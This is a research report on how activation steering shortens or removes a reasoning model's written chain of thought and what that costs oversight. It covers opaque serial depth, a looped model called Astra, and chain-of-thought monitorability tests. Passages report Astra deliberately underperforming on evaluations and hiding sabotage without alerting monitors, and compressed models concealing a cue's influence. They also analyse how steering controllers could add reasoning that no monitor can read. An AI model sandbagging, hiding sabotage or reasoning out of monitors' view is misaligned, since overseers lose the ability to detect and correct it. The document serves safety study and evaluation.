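Steering removes between a third and two thirds of the text with almost no loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, the brief prompt does nearly as well for the two distilled models, so an overseer could lose most of the same text through a change in the prompt's wording. Steering has a clearer advantage for QwQ-32B on MATH500. Even there, some of the reduction comes from cutting runaway responses. Azizi and colleagues found that many of the longest responses had exceeded their token budget or kept switching approach. Steering also leaves a lot of text to read. The shortest steered average in the table, 536 tokens, is ten times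 what Llama-3.3-70B wrote on the same benchmark when He and colleagues steered it.

To choose the strength, Azizi and colleagues limit how far steering may change the model's probabilities for the next token, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the vector's effect is roughly proportional to its strength γ, the limit is

γ = 2√ε / a

where ε is the permitted divergence and a is how far a push of strength 1 moves the scores behind the probabilities. With their ε of 0.001 and an a of 0.5, γ would be about 0.13. The limit applies to one token at a time, and small changes over thousands of tokens can still halve a solution. Stronger pushes shorten the text further, but accuracy then drops sharply.

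In *S3-CoT*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) contrasted prompts that asked for long and short reasoning to find an activation direction that controls length. They used this direction to steer the model towards shorter solutions to GSM8K problems, intervening across 5 to 15 layers. They then kept the solutions with correct answers and fine-tuned the model on them. The final model's weights produce the shorter reasoning without steering, so an auditor who looks for a steering vector at run time will find none.

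The sampling stage also gives some idea of how steering for length affects answers. In one version, Du and colleagues kept a sample only if the model gave the same answer at every length. A distilled 7B model from DeepSeek met this condition on 5,655 of 6,838 samples, but Llama-3-8B met it on only 517. Some of the difference may be the ordinary inconsistency of a weaker model.

After fine-tuning, Du and colleagues' DeepSeek model wrote 31 percent less on GSM8K and 34 percent less on MATH, but only 8 percent less on AMC23 and 13 percent less on AIME24, two harder competitions. The smaller reductions are probably due to its training examples, which were all grade-school problems, rather than to hard problems needing all that text. In the same comparison, a version of the DeepSeek model trained with rewards for brevity cut its AIME24 solutions from 14,061 tokens to 5,985 with accuracy unchanged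 at 51.1 percent, so more than half of the text was unnecessary for accuracy.

### Which sentences disappear first

Steering for brevity seems to remove checks and expressions of doubt first, largely because researchers target them. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) describes a common method, which labels steps that reflect or change direction as verbose and steps that carry out the solution as concise, then steers from verbose towards concise. *Reflection Steering* (2026) targets checking and backtracking directly and cuts reasoning tokens by 16.9 percent on average across six settings. It warns that the activations for reflection overlap with those for useful reasoning, so crude suppression may weaken both. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) lists expressing uncertainty, testing examples and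 backtracking among the behaviours that distinguish thinking models from ordinary ones. Steering for brevity therefore pushes a thinking model back towards the more linear reasoning of an ordinary model.

Azizi and colleagues do not label sentences, but their examples follow the same pattern. One problem asks for the larger of two consecutive even numbers whose product is 288. Unsteered, QwQ-32B solves a quadratic equation and gets 18. It then rechecks the result by factoring the equation as a second method and multiplying 16 by 18 in full three times. The whole solution takes 1,761 tokens. The steered solutions printed in the paper keep the mathematics but omit passages that begin with "Wait" or "Alternatively".

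*Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) comes closest to measuring how steering changes written reasoning. It steers Llama-3.1-8B on artificial logic problems. Verbs such as "think", "know" and "assume" became 16.7 percent less frequent, while connectives such as "since" and "so" became 4.8 percent more frequent. On average, steering lengthened solutions that had been correct without it by about two steps and shortened those that had been incorrect by almost ten. Much of the lost text was unproductive looping, but looping is a sign of trouble that an overseer might have wanted to see.

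These are counts of words and steps, and the method aims to improve the logic as well as shorten the text. There seems to be no published count of checks, doubts, restatements and calculations before and after steering, although researchers already have ways to produce one. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) sorts steps into verification, restatement, calculation, setup and alternative routes, mostly by cue words such as "check" or "another way". *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) has a language model apply a stricter rule, which counts a step as reflection only if it explicitly comments on the model's own reasoning.

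If a model writes "substitute 16: 16 × 18 = 288", this counts as a check under the cue-word method but as a calculation under the stricter rule. An audit that used only the stricter rule would therefore miss the loss of any check that wasn't explicitly labelled as one.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* categorizes reasoning steps, including checks, that appear to have very little effect on the model's answer. If the answer doesn't depend on these checks, steering can remove them without reducing accuracy, even though a reader could have used them to find a mistake.

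### Answers without working

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim to do without written reasoning. The models' task is to judge whether a syllogism is valid, regardless of whether its conclusion is true. Models often accept the argument that roses are flowers because both need water, even though this true conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

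Replacing the nouns with letters removes this temptation, and Maraia and colleagues tried to get the same effect inside the model. For each of five or six middle layers, they trained a small network, called an Abstractor, on the activation at the end of an ordinary syllogism. It learned to predict the activation that a version with letters would produce. At run time the model processes the problem once so that the Abstractors can make their predictions. It then processes the problem again, and the software replaces each activation h at those layers with

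(1 − α)h + αĥ

where ĥ is the prediction and α rises steadily from zero over the course of the syllogism.

Each model's score is its accuracy multiplied by one minus its bias. The bias is the gap in accuracy between problems where logic and plausibility agree and problems where they conflict. A model that gets 90 percent of the first group right and 70 percent of the second would score 80 × 0.8 = 64. Across six models, the average score in English was 58.1 without steering, 72.0 with written reasoning and 97.0 with steering. Mistral-7B went from 30.2 to 34.3 with written reasoning and to 96.1 with steering.

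The comparison favors steering because the Abstractors had trained on syllogisms of the same 24 logical forms, while the models that reasoned in writing had no such training and were prompted to finish within a few sentences. Models fine-tuned on the task averaged 95.9, so training on the task may explain most of steering's advantage. The task also needs little step-by-step reasoning. A classifier could tell from the unsteered activations whether a syllogism was valid, with about 95 percent accuracy in English, which suggests that the models had most of the information they needed before they wrote anything.

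The steered model probably writes nothing before its answer. Maraia and colleagues describe only the written-reasoning responses as containing reasoning, and their fine-tuned models learned to produce just the verdict. But they don't report the length of the steered model's responses.

One of their failed examples shows what an overseer would lose. From the premises that all cows are mammals and that some mammals are not birds, the model had to judge whether it follows that no birds are cows. The model wrote that the argument was valid because a bird is not a mammal. That claim about birds is true but isn't one of the premises, so a reader can see where outside knowledge entered. If a steered model made the same mistake with a one-word answer, the reader couldn't see this. Steering also damaged factual knowledge in other tests, so a developer would need to switch it off for most work.

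In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) moved reasoning features directly into a run without reasoning. They gave GSM8K problems to Pythia, a family of small open models, either alone or after three worked examples. They took SAE features from the run with examples, at the second layer and the last token of the prompt, and put them into the run without examples. This made the correct answer more likely in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but it had no reliable effect in the 70-million-parameter model and often did harm there.

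Chen and colleagues measured the log-probability of the correct answer but did not test whether the model would write it, so their results don't show that the swap lets the model solve the problem. In one comparison, the swap raised the log-probability by 1.2 with the top-ranked features and by 4.3 with random ones. If these are natural logarithms, an increase of 4.3 multiplies the probability by about 74. An answer that started at one in a million would rise to 74 in a million, and the model would still almost never give it.

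Chen and colleagues suggest that random features succeed because useful information is spread widely. But there may be a simpler problem, because they trained separate SAEs for the two kinds of prompt. Unless a single SAE encoded both runs, the same position in the two lists would stand for unrelated features. The study provides little evidence about whether steering can replace written steps.

### Evidence on hard tasks

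On problems that are hard for models of this size, steering has improved accuracy most clearly when the model still writes out its reasoning. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3 models only during steps that began with an unusually uncertain next token. They first built a bank of vectors for such points by contrasting continuations that another model judged to make progress with continuations that it judged did not. The software finds the stored situation closest to the current one and applies one of that situation's vectors until the step ends.

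Qwen3-4B improved from 63.3 to 70.0 percent on AIME 2025 and from 42.5 to 48.3 percent on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. With four attempts per problem, it solved 25 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 21. Both test sets are small, but Zhang and colleagues found gains on all six of their mathematics benchmarks. The model reasoned in writing throughout, with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

The evidence that steering replaces written reasoning on hard tasks is therefore very weak. With compression, models can reach the same accuracy on competition problems using half the text or less, but each solution still takes more than a thousand tokens. No steered model in these experiments solved such problems without written steps. Few experiments tested this, since most aimed to improve or shorten the text, so the lack of a positive result is also weak evidence that it can't be done.

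| Method | Text left | Accuracy change | Task difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of base and thinking model, 32B (Venhoff and colleagues) | Full solution | 61.1% to 81.8%; thinking model alone 95.8% | Moderate: MATH500 |
| Last-layer vector from reinforcement learning, Qwen 7B (Sinii and colleagues) | Full solution | Up about 14 points; "To" alone gives 10 to 11 | Moderate to hard: six maths benchmarks |
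| Steering at uncertain steps, Qwen3-4B (Zhang and colleagues) | Full solution, up to 32,768 tokens | 42.5% to 48.3% | Hard: HMMT 2025 |
| Compression vector, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (Azizi and colleagues) | 39% | 88.8% to 89.0% | Moderate: MATH500 |
| Fine-tuning on steered samples, DeepSeek 7B (Du and colleagues) | 87% | None: 51.1% | Hard: AIME24 |
| Abstractors, six models (Maraia and colleagues) | Probably only the verdict | Bias-adjusted score from 58.1 to 97.0 | Easy: two-premise syllogisms |
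| Feature swap, Pythia-2.8B (Chen and colleagues) | No generated text scored | Not measured; correct answer more likely | Easy for current models: GSM8K |

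## How much reasoning a steered model can do without writing it

None of the steered models described so far solved hard problems without writing out their reasoning, but few experiments tested for this. The architecture provides further evidence. A transformer can take only a limited number of dependent steps between tokens, since a late layer's result can return to an early layer only as a written token. Researchers can calculate this limit and check whether steering raises it.

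### Counting the longest unread chain

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable step. They break a model's arithmetic into simple operations on one or two numbers and assume that independent operations happen at the same time. Adding four numbers then takes 2 steps, because the two pairs can be added first and their subtotals second. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

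The worked example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative.

- The first layer has only one input, so it needs a multiplication and a check for negative totals, which makes 2 steps.
- The second layer needs a multiplication, 2 steps to add four products, and the check, which makes 4.
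- The output needs a multiplication and 2 steps of addition, which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With 400 units in each layer, the two sums would take 9 steps each. The depth would rise only to 23, although the network would do far more arithmetic.

For a full model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues first mark which points count as readable, normally the input and output tokens. Then

opaque serial depth = max over readable points u of [depth of the shallowest circuit that computes u from earlier readable points]

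The circuit must be of reasonable size, since a gigantic lookup table could give a shallow circuit for anything. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit in general, so in practice researchers count the steps in one circuit that works, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

For an ordinary transformer with L layers, activations of D numbers and T tokens of text, the bound is O(L(log T + log D)), where O means "up to a constant factor". Each layer sums products over the D entries of an activation, and attention sums contributions from up to T positions. Doubling the text adds only one step to each attention sum.

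In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activation back in as the next input without writing anything. If nobody can read these activations, N such steps form one unread chain of N passes through the model, and the bound becomes O(N·L(log T + log D)).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also work out the figure for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the most recent 512 tokens, and each contributes 169 steps. The other four can attend to the whole text and contribute 151 + 2·log₂ T each. Reading in a token and scoring the next one add another 48, so the total is

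22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2·log₂ T) + 48 = 4,370 + 8·log₂ T

At the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15 and the depth is 4,490. At 1,024 tokens the depth is 4,450, so length has little effect on depth.

Suppose Gemma took 100 steps before answering. If it wrote each one as a token, its opaque serial depth would still be 4,490, because the count restarts at each readable token. If someone retrained it to pass vectors between steps instead, the depth would be 100 × 4,490 = 449,000. The model does about the same amount of computation either way, but in the first case a monitor can read the 100 tokens it writes before answering.

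The vectors could also carry far more information than written tokens. Gemma has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so one token carries at most 18 bits back to the first layer. An activation of 1,152 numbers at 16 bits each holds up to 18,432 bits, about a thousand times as much.

### What steering adds to the chain

Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't analyse steering, but their counting rules extend to it. The steering figures below are this report's own derivation from those rules, not published results.

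A fixed vector adds nothing. Each layer computes some function f of the incoming activation x and adds it back, so h = x + f(x). With steering, the next layer receives

h + αv = (x + αv) + f(x)

The software can add αv to x while the layer computes f(x), so steering doesn't lengthen the longest chain of sequential computation steps, even if the software adds a vector at every layer and every token.

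Steering through an SAE can take a few more steps. For an SAE with 16,384 features attached to Gemma, encoding takes a multiplication, 11 steps of addition over 1,152 entries and one step to set small values to zero, for a total of 13 steps. Changing the feature takes 1 step. Decoding takes a multiplication and 14 steps of addition, for a total of 15. Subtracting the original reconstruction and adding the difference to h take 2 more. The total is 31 steps, less than 1 percent of the model's depth. If the decoder is linear and the software always raises the feature by the same amount, the change is a fixed vector and these 31 steps aren't needed.

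A controller with memory can add serial steps of unwritten reasoning at each token. It would read an activation, update a hidden state and use that state to choose how to steer next. If it reads and writes at the same layer, each token adds only the steps in the update. If it reads the last layer and writes to the first, each token adds a whole forward pass, because information can then get from late layers to early ones without going through the text. The table assumes that an update takes 30 steps.

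| Change to Gemma 3 1B | Longest unread chain |
|---|---|
| None | 4,490 |
| Fixed vector, at any number of layers | 4,490 |
| SAE encode and decode at one layer | 4,521 |
| SAE encode and decode at all 26 layers | 5,296 |
| Controller with memory, reading and writing at the same layer, over 100 tokens | about 7,500 |
| Controller with memory, reading the last layer and writing to the first, over 100 tokens | about 452,000 |

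The last controller would give Gemma as much room for unread reasoning as retraining it to think in vectors, without changing a single weight.

Some published methods fall between these cases. Maraia and colleagues run the model on each syllogism twice, but this doesn't double the depth if each Abstractor reads and writes at the same layer. Information then never moves back to an earlier layer, and only the Abstractors themselves lengthen the chain. In Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid, the thinking model finishes its pass before the software picks a vector for the base model, so the chain can be up to two passes long before it ends in a token.

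Zhang and colleagues' method is harder to classify. When the model is uncertain, their software chooses a vector and applies it for the rest of that reasoning step. Each choice affects the activations that determine the next one, so strictly speaking, the unread chain extends through the whole solution. But the chain carries very little information. Picking one vector from a bank of 1,000 conveys about 10 bits, less than a single token, and the software could log each choice. Opaque serial depth measures only the length of a chain, so here it would greatly exaggerate how much hidden reasoning is possible.

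By this calculation, fixed steering can raise accuracy in two ways. It can start written reasoning, which passes the extra serial computation through tokens that a monitor can read, or it can help the model make better use of the depth it already has. The baker problem takes three dependent calculations, and even Gemma has thousands of steps available, so a model that fails the problem when it answers directly probably has enough depth. It may not have learned to chain the calculations in one pass, or it may commit to a guess too early. A vector that corrected either fault would raise accuracy without producing any written reasoning for a monitor to read. The 13 extra logic puzzles that Llama-3.1-8B got right in three-token answers may be an example.

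A fixed steering vector can't supply a long serial computation that the model doesn't write out. When He and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B, it wrote only about a fifth as much text as it did under the reasoning prompt, so it had about a fifth as many forward passes to chain together. The steered model therefore either did the work of the missing text within the remaining passes or didn't need that work to reach its answer.

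Some tasks do seem to need long chains, such as planning a series of moves when the result of each is uncertain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that most complexity theorists believe low-depth circuits can't solve this problem in general. But that belief concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so a small plan may still fit well within 4,490 steps.

### Which steps count as readable

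All these figures depend on treating tokens as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that decision to whoever applies the measure. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets a stricter standard. A step counts as a readable stop only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, its outputs are still limited to the tokens it learned that way, and nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data. Invented symbols and blends of several tokens do not qualify.

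The stricter standard comes with a more generous idea of a single step, which may be any function of two 32-bit numbers. Gemma 3 1B therefore comes out at 1,954 instead of 4,490. For a standard transformer with activations of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, very close to the detailed count. They found no open model with written reasoning above 17,000. In open models, depth has grown with roughly the fourth root of the number of active parameters, and they project that it would double every three to four years if current trends continued. A thousand steps of latent reasoning would multiply it by a thousand at once.

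Their rules also cover a case close to steering. If a model writes code that someone uses to find a steering vector, the depth doesn't increase, because people can read the code. The depth does increase if the system turns final-layer activations directly into a steering vector, because that leaves no readable step in between. This agrees with the derivation above, in which depth jumps when unread late activations return to early layers.

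The standard does not account for the quality of the written reasoning, because Sheffield and colleagues want a figure that developers can calculate before training. Text that training has garbled still counts as readable, and so would the terse working of a steered Llama. An overseer can therefore lose four fifths of the text without any change in the reported depth.

A high step count can also be misleading. About 12,200 of the steps counted for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese open model, come from a routine that repeatedly rescales a set of 16 numbers. The routine has no learned parameters and can't be doing any reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition.

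DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth depends heavily on which steps count as readable. This Google model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly, passing both the tokens and a vector for each position from one revision to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) puts the depth at 608,016 for 48 revisions if the states between revisions are unreadable. That is 28.6 times the 21,235 of the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. Forty-eight revisions is the worst case. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut its depth to about a third.

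Engels and colleagues then restricted each vector to information about a few likely tokens, either the top eight or those with a probability above 3 percent. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. If those tokens count as readable, the depth falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the ordinary model. Researchers could test a controller's hidden state in a similar way, by reducing it to words and checking whether the steering still works.

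These bounds come from an automatic calculator, so differences of 30 or 100 times are more informative than differences of 1.5 times. For the Gemma 3 models, the calculator's figures were about 28 percent higher than those worked out by hand. It gives 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the larger, conventional Gemma 4 31B. That runs against a suggestion Brown-Cohen and colleagues made using the same calculator, that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, are likely to be shallower than others.

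### OpenAI's statement about Astra

Public dispute over the measure began in September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used recurrent depth. A recurrent-depth, or looped, model runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. Fortune (2026) explained that this method saves computing power but leaves some reasoning steps out of natural language. Hashim (2026) reported in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper, said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

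Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on X that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*). If that is right, Astra is very different from a model that reasons in vectors for a thousand steps. Looping layers doesn't in itself make a model harder to monitor, since 32 layers run twice are no deeper than 64 layers run once.

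The statement gives depth relative to a model whose own depth OpenAI has not published. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Greenblatt also asked whether OpenAI has set the number of loops low and could easily increase it. Depth also depends on how the loops store their memory of earlier tokens. If all the loops share one memory, a late loop's result at one token can reach an early loop at the next, so the depth grows with every token. Pachocki's post doesn't specify whether Astra's loops share a memory.

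Looped models also create a possible exception to the conclusion about fixed vectors. Some designs let the model vary the number of loops for each token. A vector that made such a model loop more times would increase its unread computation, up to any maximum the developer set. A vector can't do this in an ordinary transformer, because the number of layers is fixed.

### What models solve without writing

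A model's depth limits how much reasoning it can do without writing it down, and tests without written reasoning measure how much it achieves within that limit. After Astra's release, outside researchers ran it on *Think Fast*, a collection of such tests that Gould and colleagues had published earlier in 2026. Most of the tests require the model to answer in a single token. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

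| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM1k) | 84 | 97 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3 | 15 |

GSM1k is modeled on GSM8K, the benchmark used for most of the steering results. Astra scores higher on GSM1k without writing any reasoning than the steered Llama-3.3-70B did on GSM8K with short written solutions. So an overseer can't assume that a current frontier model needs written reasoning for a task just because a smaller model did.

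The researchers also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.5's was about 3 minutes. Astra's is hard to estimate because it scored at least 98 percent on ten of the tests, and a direct fit gives an implausible 2.5 hours. When the researchers added ten imaginary tests of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Nobody has checked that assumption, and Astra might well pass some two-hour tasks. The evidence supports a horizon above 8 minutes more strongly than any particular figure.

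*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) attributes such gains to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Greater depth could also explain them. The time-horizon research suggests that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the horizon, though several factors confound this result. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, from 3 minutes to about 19. The close match with the estimate for Astra is partly luck, and extra loops probably help less than extra layers. Still, the public evidence isn't enough to tell a deeper model from one that uses the same depth better.

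A smaller, informal test shows where Astra's ability begins to fail. One question asks the model to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30 percent of the time. When the question replaced "Belgrade" with the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70 percent. It fell to 62 percent when the model also had to work out the river from the city of Ulm, and to 20 percent when it had to identify Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. Sol never exceeded 4 percent on these three versions. Each extra fact made Astra less reliable, even though the chains were much shorter than its limit on arithmetic steps would allow.

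Opaque serial depth also doesn't count parallel computation. When researchers tested Astra on *Think Fast*, they appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition problem. The numbers are irrelevant to the problem, but they give the model more positions at which to compute, and accuracy rose by about 12 points. On other tasks the gains were smaller or absent, and on one the padding lowered accuracy. In Gemma, lengthening a text from 100 tokens to 600 would add only about 20 steps of depth. A model can therefore get much better at solving problems without written reasoning while its opaque serial depth barely increases.

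A bound on depth may also be too loose to rule out much misbehaviour. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has consulted specialists in circuit complexity, says they agree that such a bound is useful only if it is very low, and he calls a bound in the hundreds a "fake bound". He seems to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models already take thousands of elementary steps. By contrast, Joey Yudelson roughly estimates that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage.

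Some evasion takes little reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection in tests, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without alerting the monitor, and could sometimes hide certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI saw no sign that the model concealed reasoning in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Those are also the tasks on which a fixed steering vector could raise performance without producing any text for a monitor to read.

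## What a monitor learns from written reasoning

When steering leaves less text, an overseer loses whatever the missing text would have revealed. The broadest measurements of what written reasoning reveals come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, which describes 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. OpenAI summarises the paper in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Guan, Wang and colleagues later released most of the datasets and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), so anyone who can steer an open model could run many of the same tests on it.

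### Three kinds of test

In an intervention test, researchers add something to the model's input, such as a hint at the answer, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the addition changed what the model did. They run each question with and without the addition, so they know how often it makes a difference.

Process tests use problems that have only a few valid routes to the answer. Experts list the routes, for example by naming the theorems each one needs, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. The short steered solution to the baker problem has the right answer but would fail a process test that listed the multiplication as a step. A clear solution would also fail if it used a route the experts hadn't thought of.

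In outcome-property tests, the monitor predicts something that researchers can check in the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) describes a test in which the model gets a question about a chart without the chart. The monitor reads the model's reasoning but not its final answer, and predicts whether the model will admit that the chart is missing.

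### The score

Intervention tests are the hardest to score, because nobody can tell from a single answer whether the cue caused it. A model that picks C after a hint towards C might have picked C anyway. The score therefore relies on comparing rates. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set out the formula:

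score = TPR × √(TNR without the cue × TNR with the cue)

TNR, the true-negative rate, is the share of runs that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. Without the cue, that covers every run. With it, it covers the runs in which the model didn't give the cued answer. TPR, the true-positive rate, estimates the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags:

TPR = min(1, share of cued answers flagged / R), where R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

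Here p₁ and p₀ are the rates at which the model gives the cued answer with and without the cue.

Suppose the model gives the cued answer in 60 of 100 runs with the cue and in 20 of 100 without it. The cue then accounts for at least 40 of the 60, so R is 2/3. If the monitor flags 30 of the 60, TPR is 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75. If both true-negative rates are 95 percent, the score is 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.71. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

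The TPR of 0.75 is a best case, because it assumes that all 30 flags fell on the 40 answers the cue caused. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that this is an upper bound and derived a matching lower one. In the worst case, the monitor flagged all 20 answers that the model would have given anyway and only 10 of the 40 that the cue caused, so the true TPR could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The bounds meet only if the model never gives the cued answer without the cue. In one of Fu and colleagues' training experiments, the score based on the upper bound rose by 12 points while the one based on the lower bound fell by 6, so whether a change appears to help can depend on which bound is used.

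This affects any comparison of steered and unsteered models. If steering changed only the number of uncued runs that gave the cued answer, from 20 to 30, TPR would rise from 0.75 to 1. The steered model would look more monitorable even though its text revealed no more than before.

### Reasoning compared with actions and answers

OpenAI gave some monitors a model's written reasoning and others only its actions and final answers. The monitors with the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting. When OpenAI let the monitors think for longer about runs by its o4-mini model, those that could read the reasoning also improved faster.

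The advantage doesn't extend to every behaviour. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether the reasoning reveals that a model is going along with a user's mistaken moral judgment. Losing the text would therefore do little to weaken oversight of that behaviour.

A monitor that sees only actions and answers is the closest existing stand-in for the overseer of a steered model that writes no reasoning. The match is inexact because OpenAI's models did write reasoning, which the researchers hid from the monitor, and a model that never writes any may act differently. Many of the steering results also concern questions with a one-letter or one-number answer, which gives a monitor much less information than a coding agent's actions do.

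### Length, model size and reinforcement learning

OpenAI reports that models are easier to monitor when they think for longer. It trained models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal capability. A smaller model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model needs more computing power to reach the same capability, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. Steering a model to write less is a way to avoid that tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be noise.

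Reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability in the two frontier training runs that OpenAI examined, where it rose early and then stayed roughly level. Other rewards may have other effects. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested two models that other researchers had trained with rewards for cheating. Detection fell from 75 to 25 percent (on small samples) over the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, but stayed at 88 percent or above for the much larger GPT-OSS 120B.

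A higher effort setting may change more than the number of tokens, so OpenAI's finding about length doesn't prove that shortening the reasoning makes a model harder to monitor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested shortening directly. They used several kinds of length pressure to train three small thinking models to solve math problems in fewer tokens, then ran two intervention tests on them.

In the first test, the model advises a user whose opinions appear in a profile or must be inferred from emails and browsing history. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some wrote 70 percent less. Even the shortest traces opened by summarising the user's profile and related the advice to the user's views. In the second test, a medical question includes a claim that most colleagues, or most doctors, favour a particular wrong answer. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less,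 but under the tightest length target all three lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The drop depended much more on how far training had compressed the text relative to the original model than on how many tokens remained. The most compressed Olmo model wrote longer traces than one of the Qwen3-8B versions, yet scored 0.49 against 0.83. The way the cue's influence was obscured also differed between the compressed models. Qwen3-8B's traces often left it out. Among responses that gave the cued answer, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40 percent, up from 6 percent. Qwen3-4B's traces still mentioned the colleagues' opinion but presented it as agreeing with a diagnosis already reached on medical grounds, which gives a monitor no reason to suspect that the opinion decided the answer. This happened in 37 percent of such responses, up from 11 percent.

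Other results suggest that the content of written reasoning matters more than its length. Engels and colleagues found DiffusionGemma about as monitorable as the corresponding Gemma model, even though it reasons more briefly on OpenAI's evaluations. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning became harder to monitor after compression. Further training recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability while keeping 80 percent of the token savings.

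### A trace cut from 268 tokens to 53

Nobody seems to have measured the monitorability of the steered Llama-3.3-70B, so the loss has to be inferred. Steering shortened its average response by 80 percent, from 268 tokens to 53, a somewhat larger cut than the 70 percent at which the medical scores dropped. If the same pattern holds, a monitor would still catch many influences that the model states openly, but the monitorability score would fall by more than 0.2 for influences that the model can easily leave out or present as agreement.

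The absolute length of the steered model's responses suggests a larger loss. A sentence explaining that the user's politics shaped the advice takes about 20 tokens, more than a third of the model's average response. Some of Lewis-Lim and colleagues' compressed models still wrote about 350 tokens.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller loss. The steering changed one token position, whereas Lewis-Lim and colleagues changed their models' weights. Llama-3.3-70B was not trained as a thinking model, so its 268 tokens probably contained fewer asides for steering to remove. Grade-school arithmetic also rarely involves an outside influence for a monitor to find, so the inference matters mainly for a developer who uses the same vector on other tasks.

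The loss also depends on which prompt steering replaces. Steering gives the overseer less to read than a reasoning prompt would, but more than four times as much as the direct prompt, under which the model wrote 12 tokens.

### Control over what the reasoning says

A monitor can rely on written reasoning only if the model can't easily edit out incriminating content. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested this indirectly, with more than 13,000 tasks that pair a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding a certain keyword or writing only in lower case. Across 13 models, compliance ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percent. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway.

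Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, and models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning cut one OLMo model's control score by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI found the results reassuring, since a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning may also be unable to keep out a plan. But OpenAI acknowledges that following a user's formatting rule is only a rough proxy for hiding a plan.

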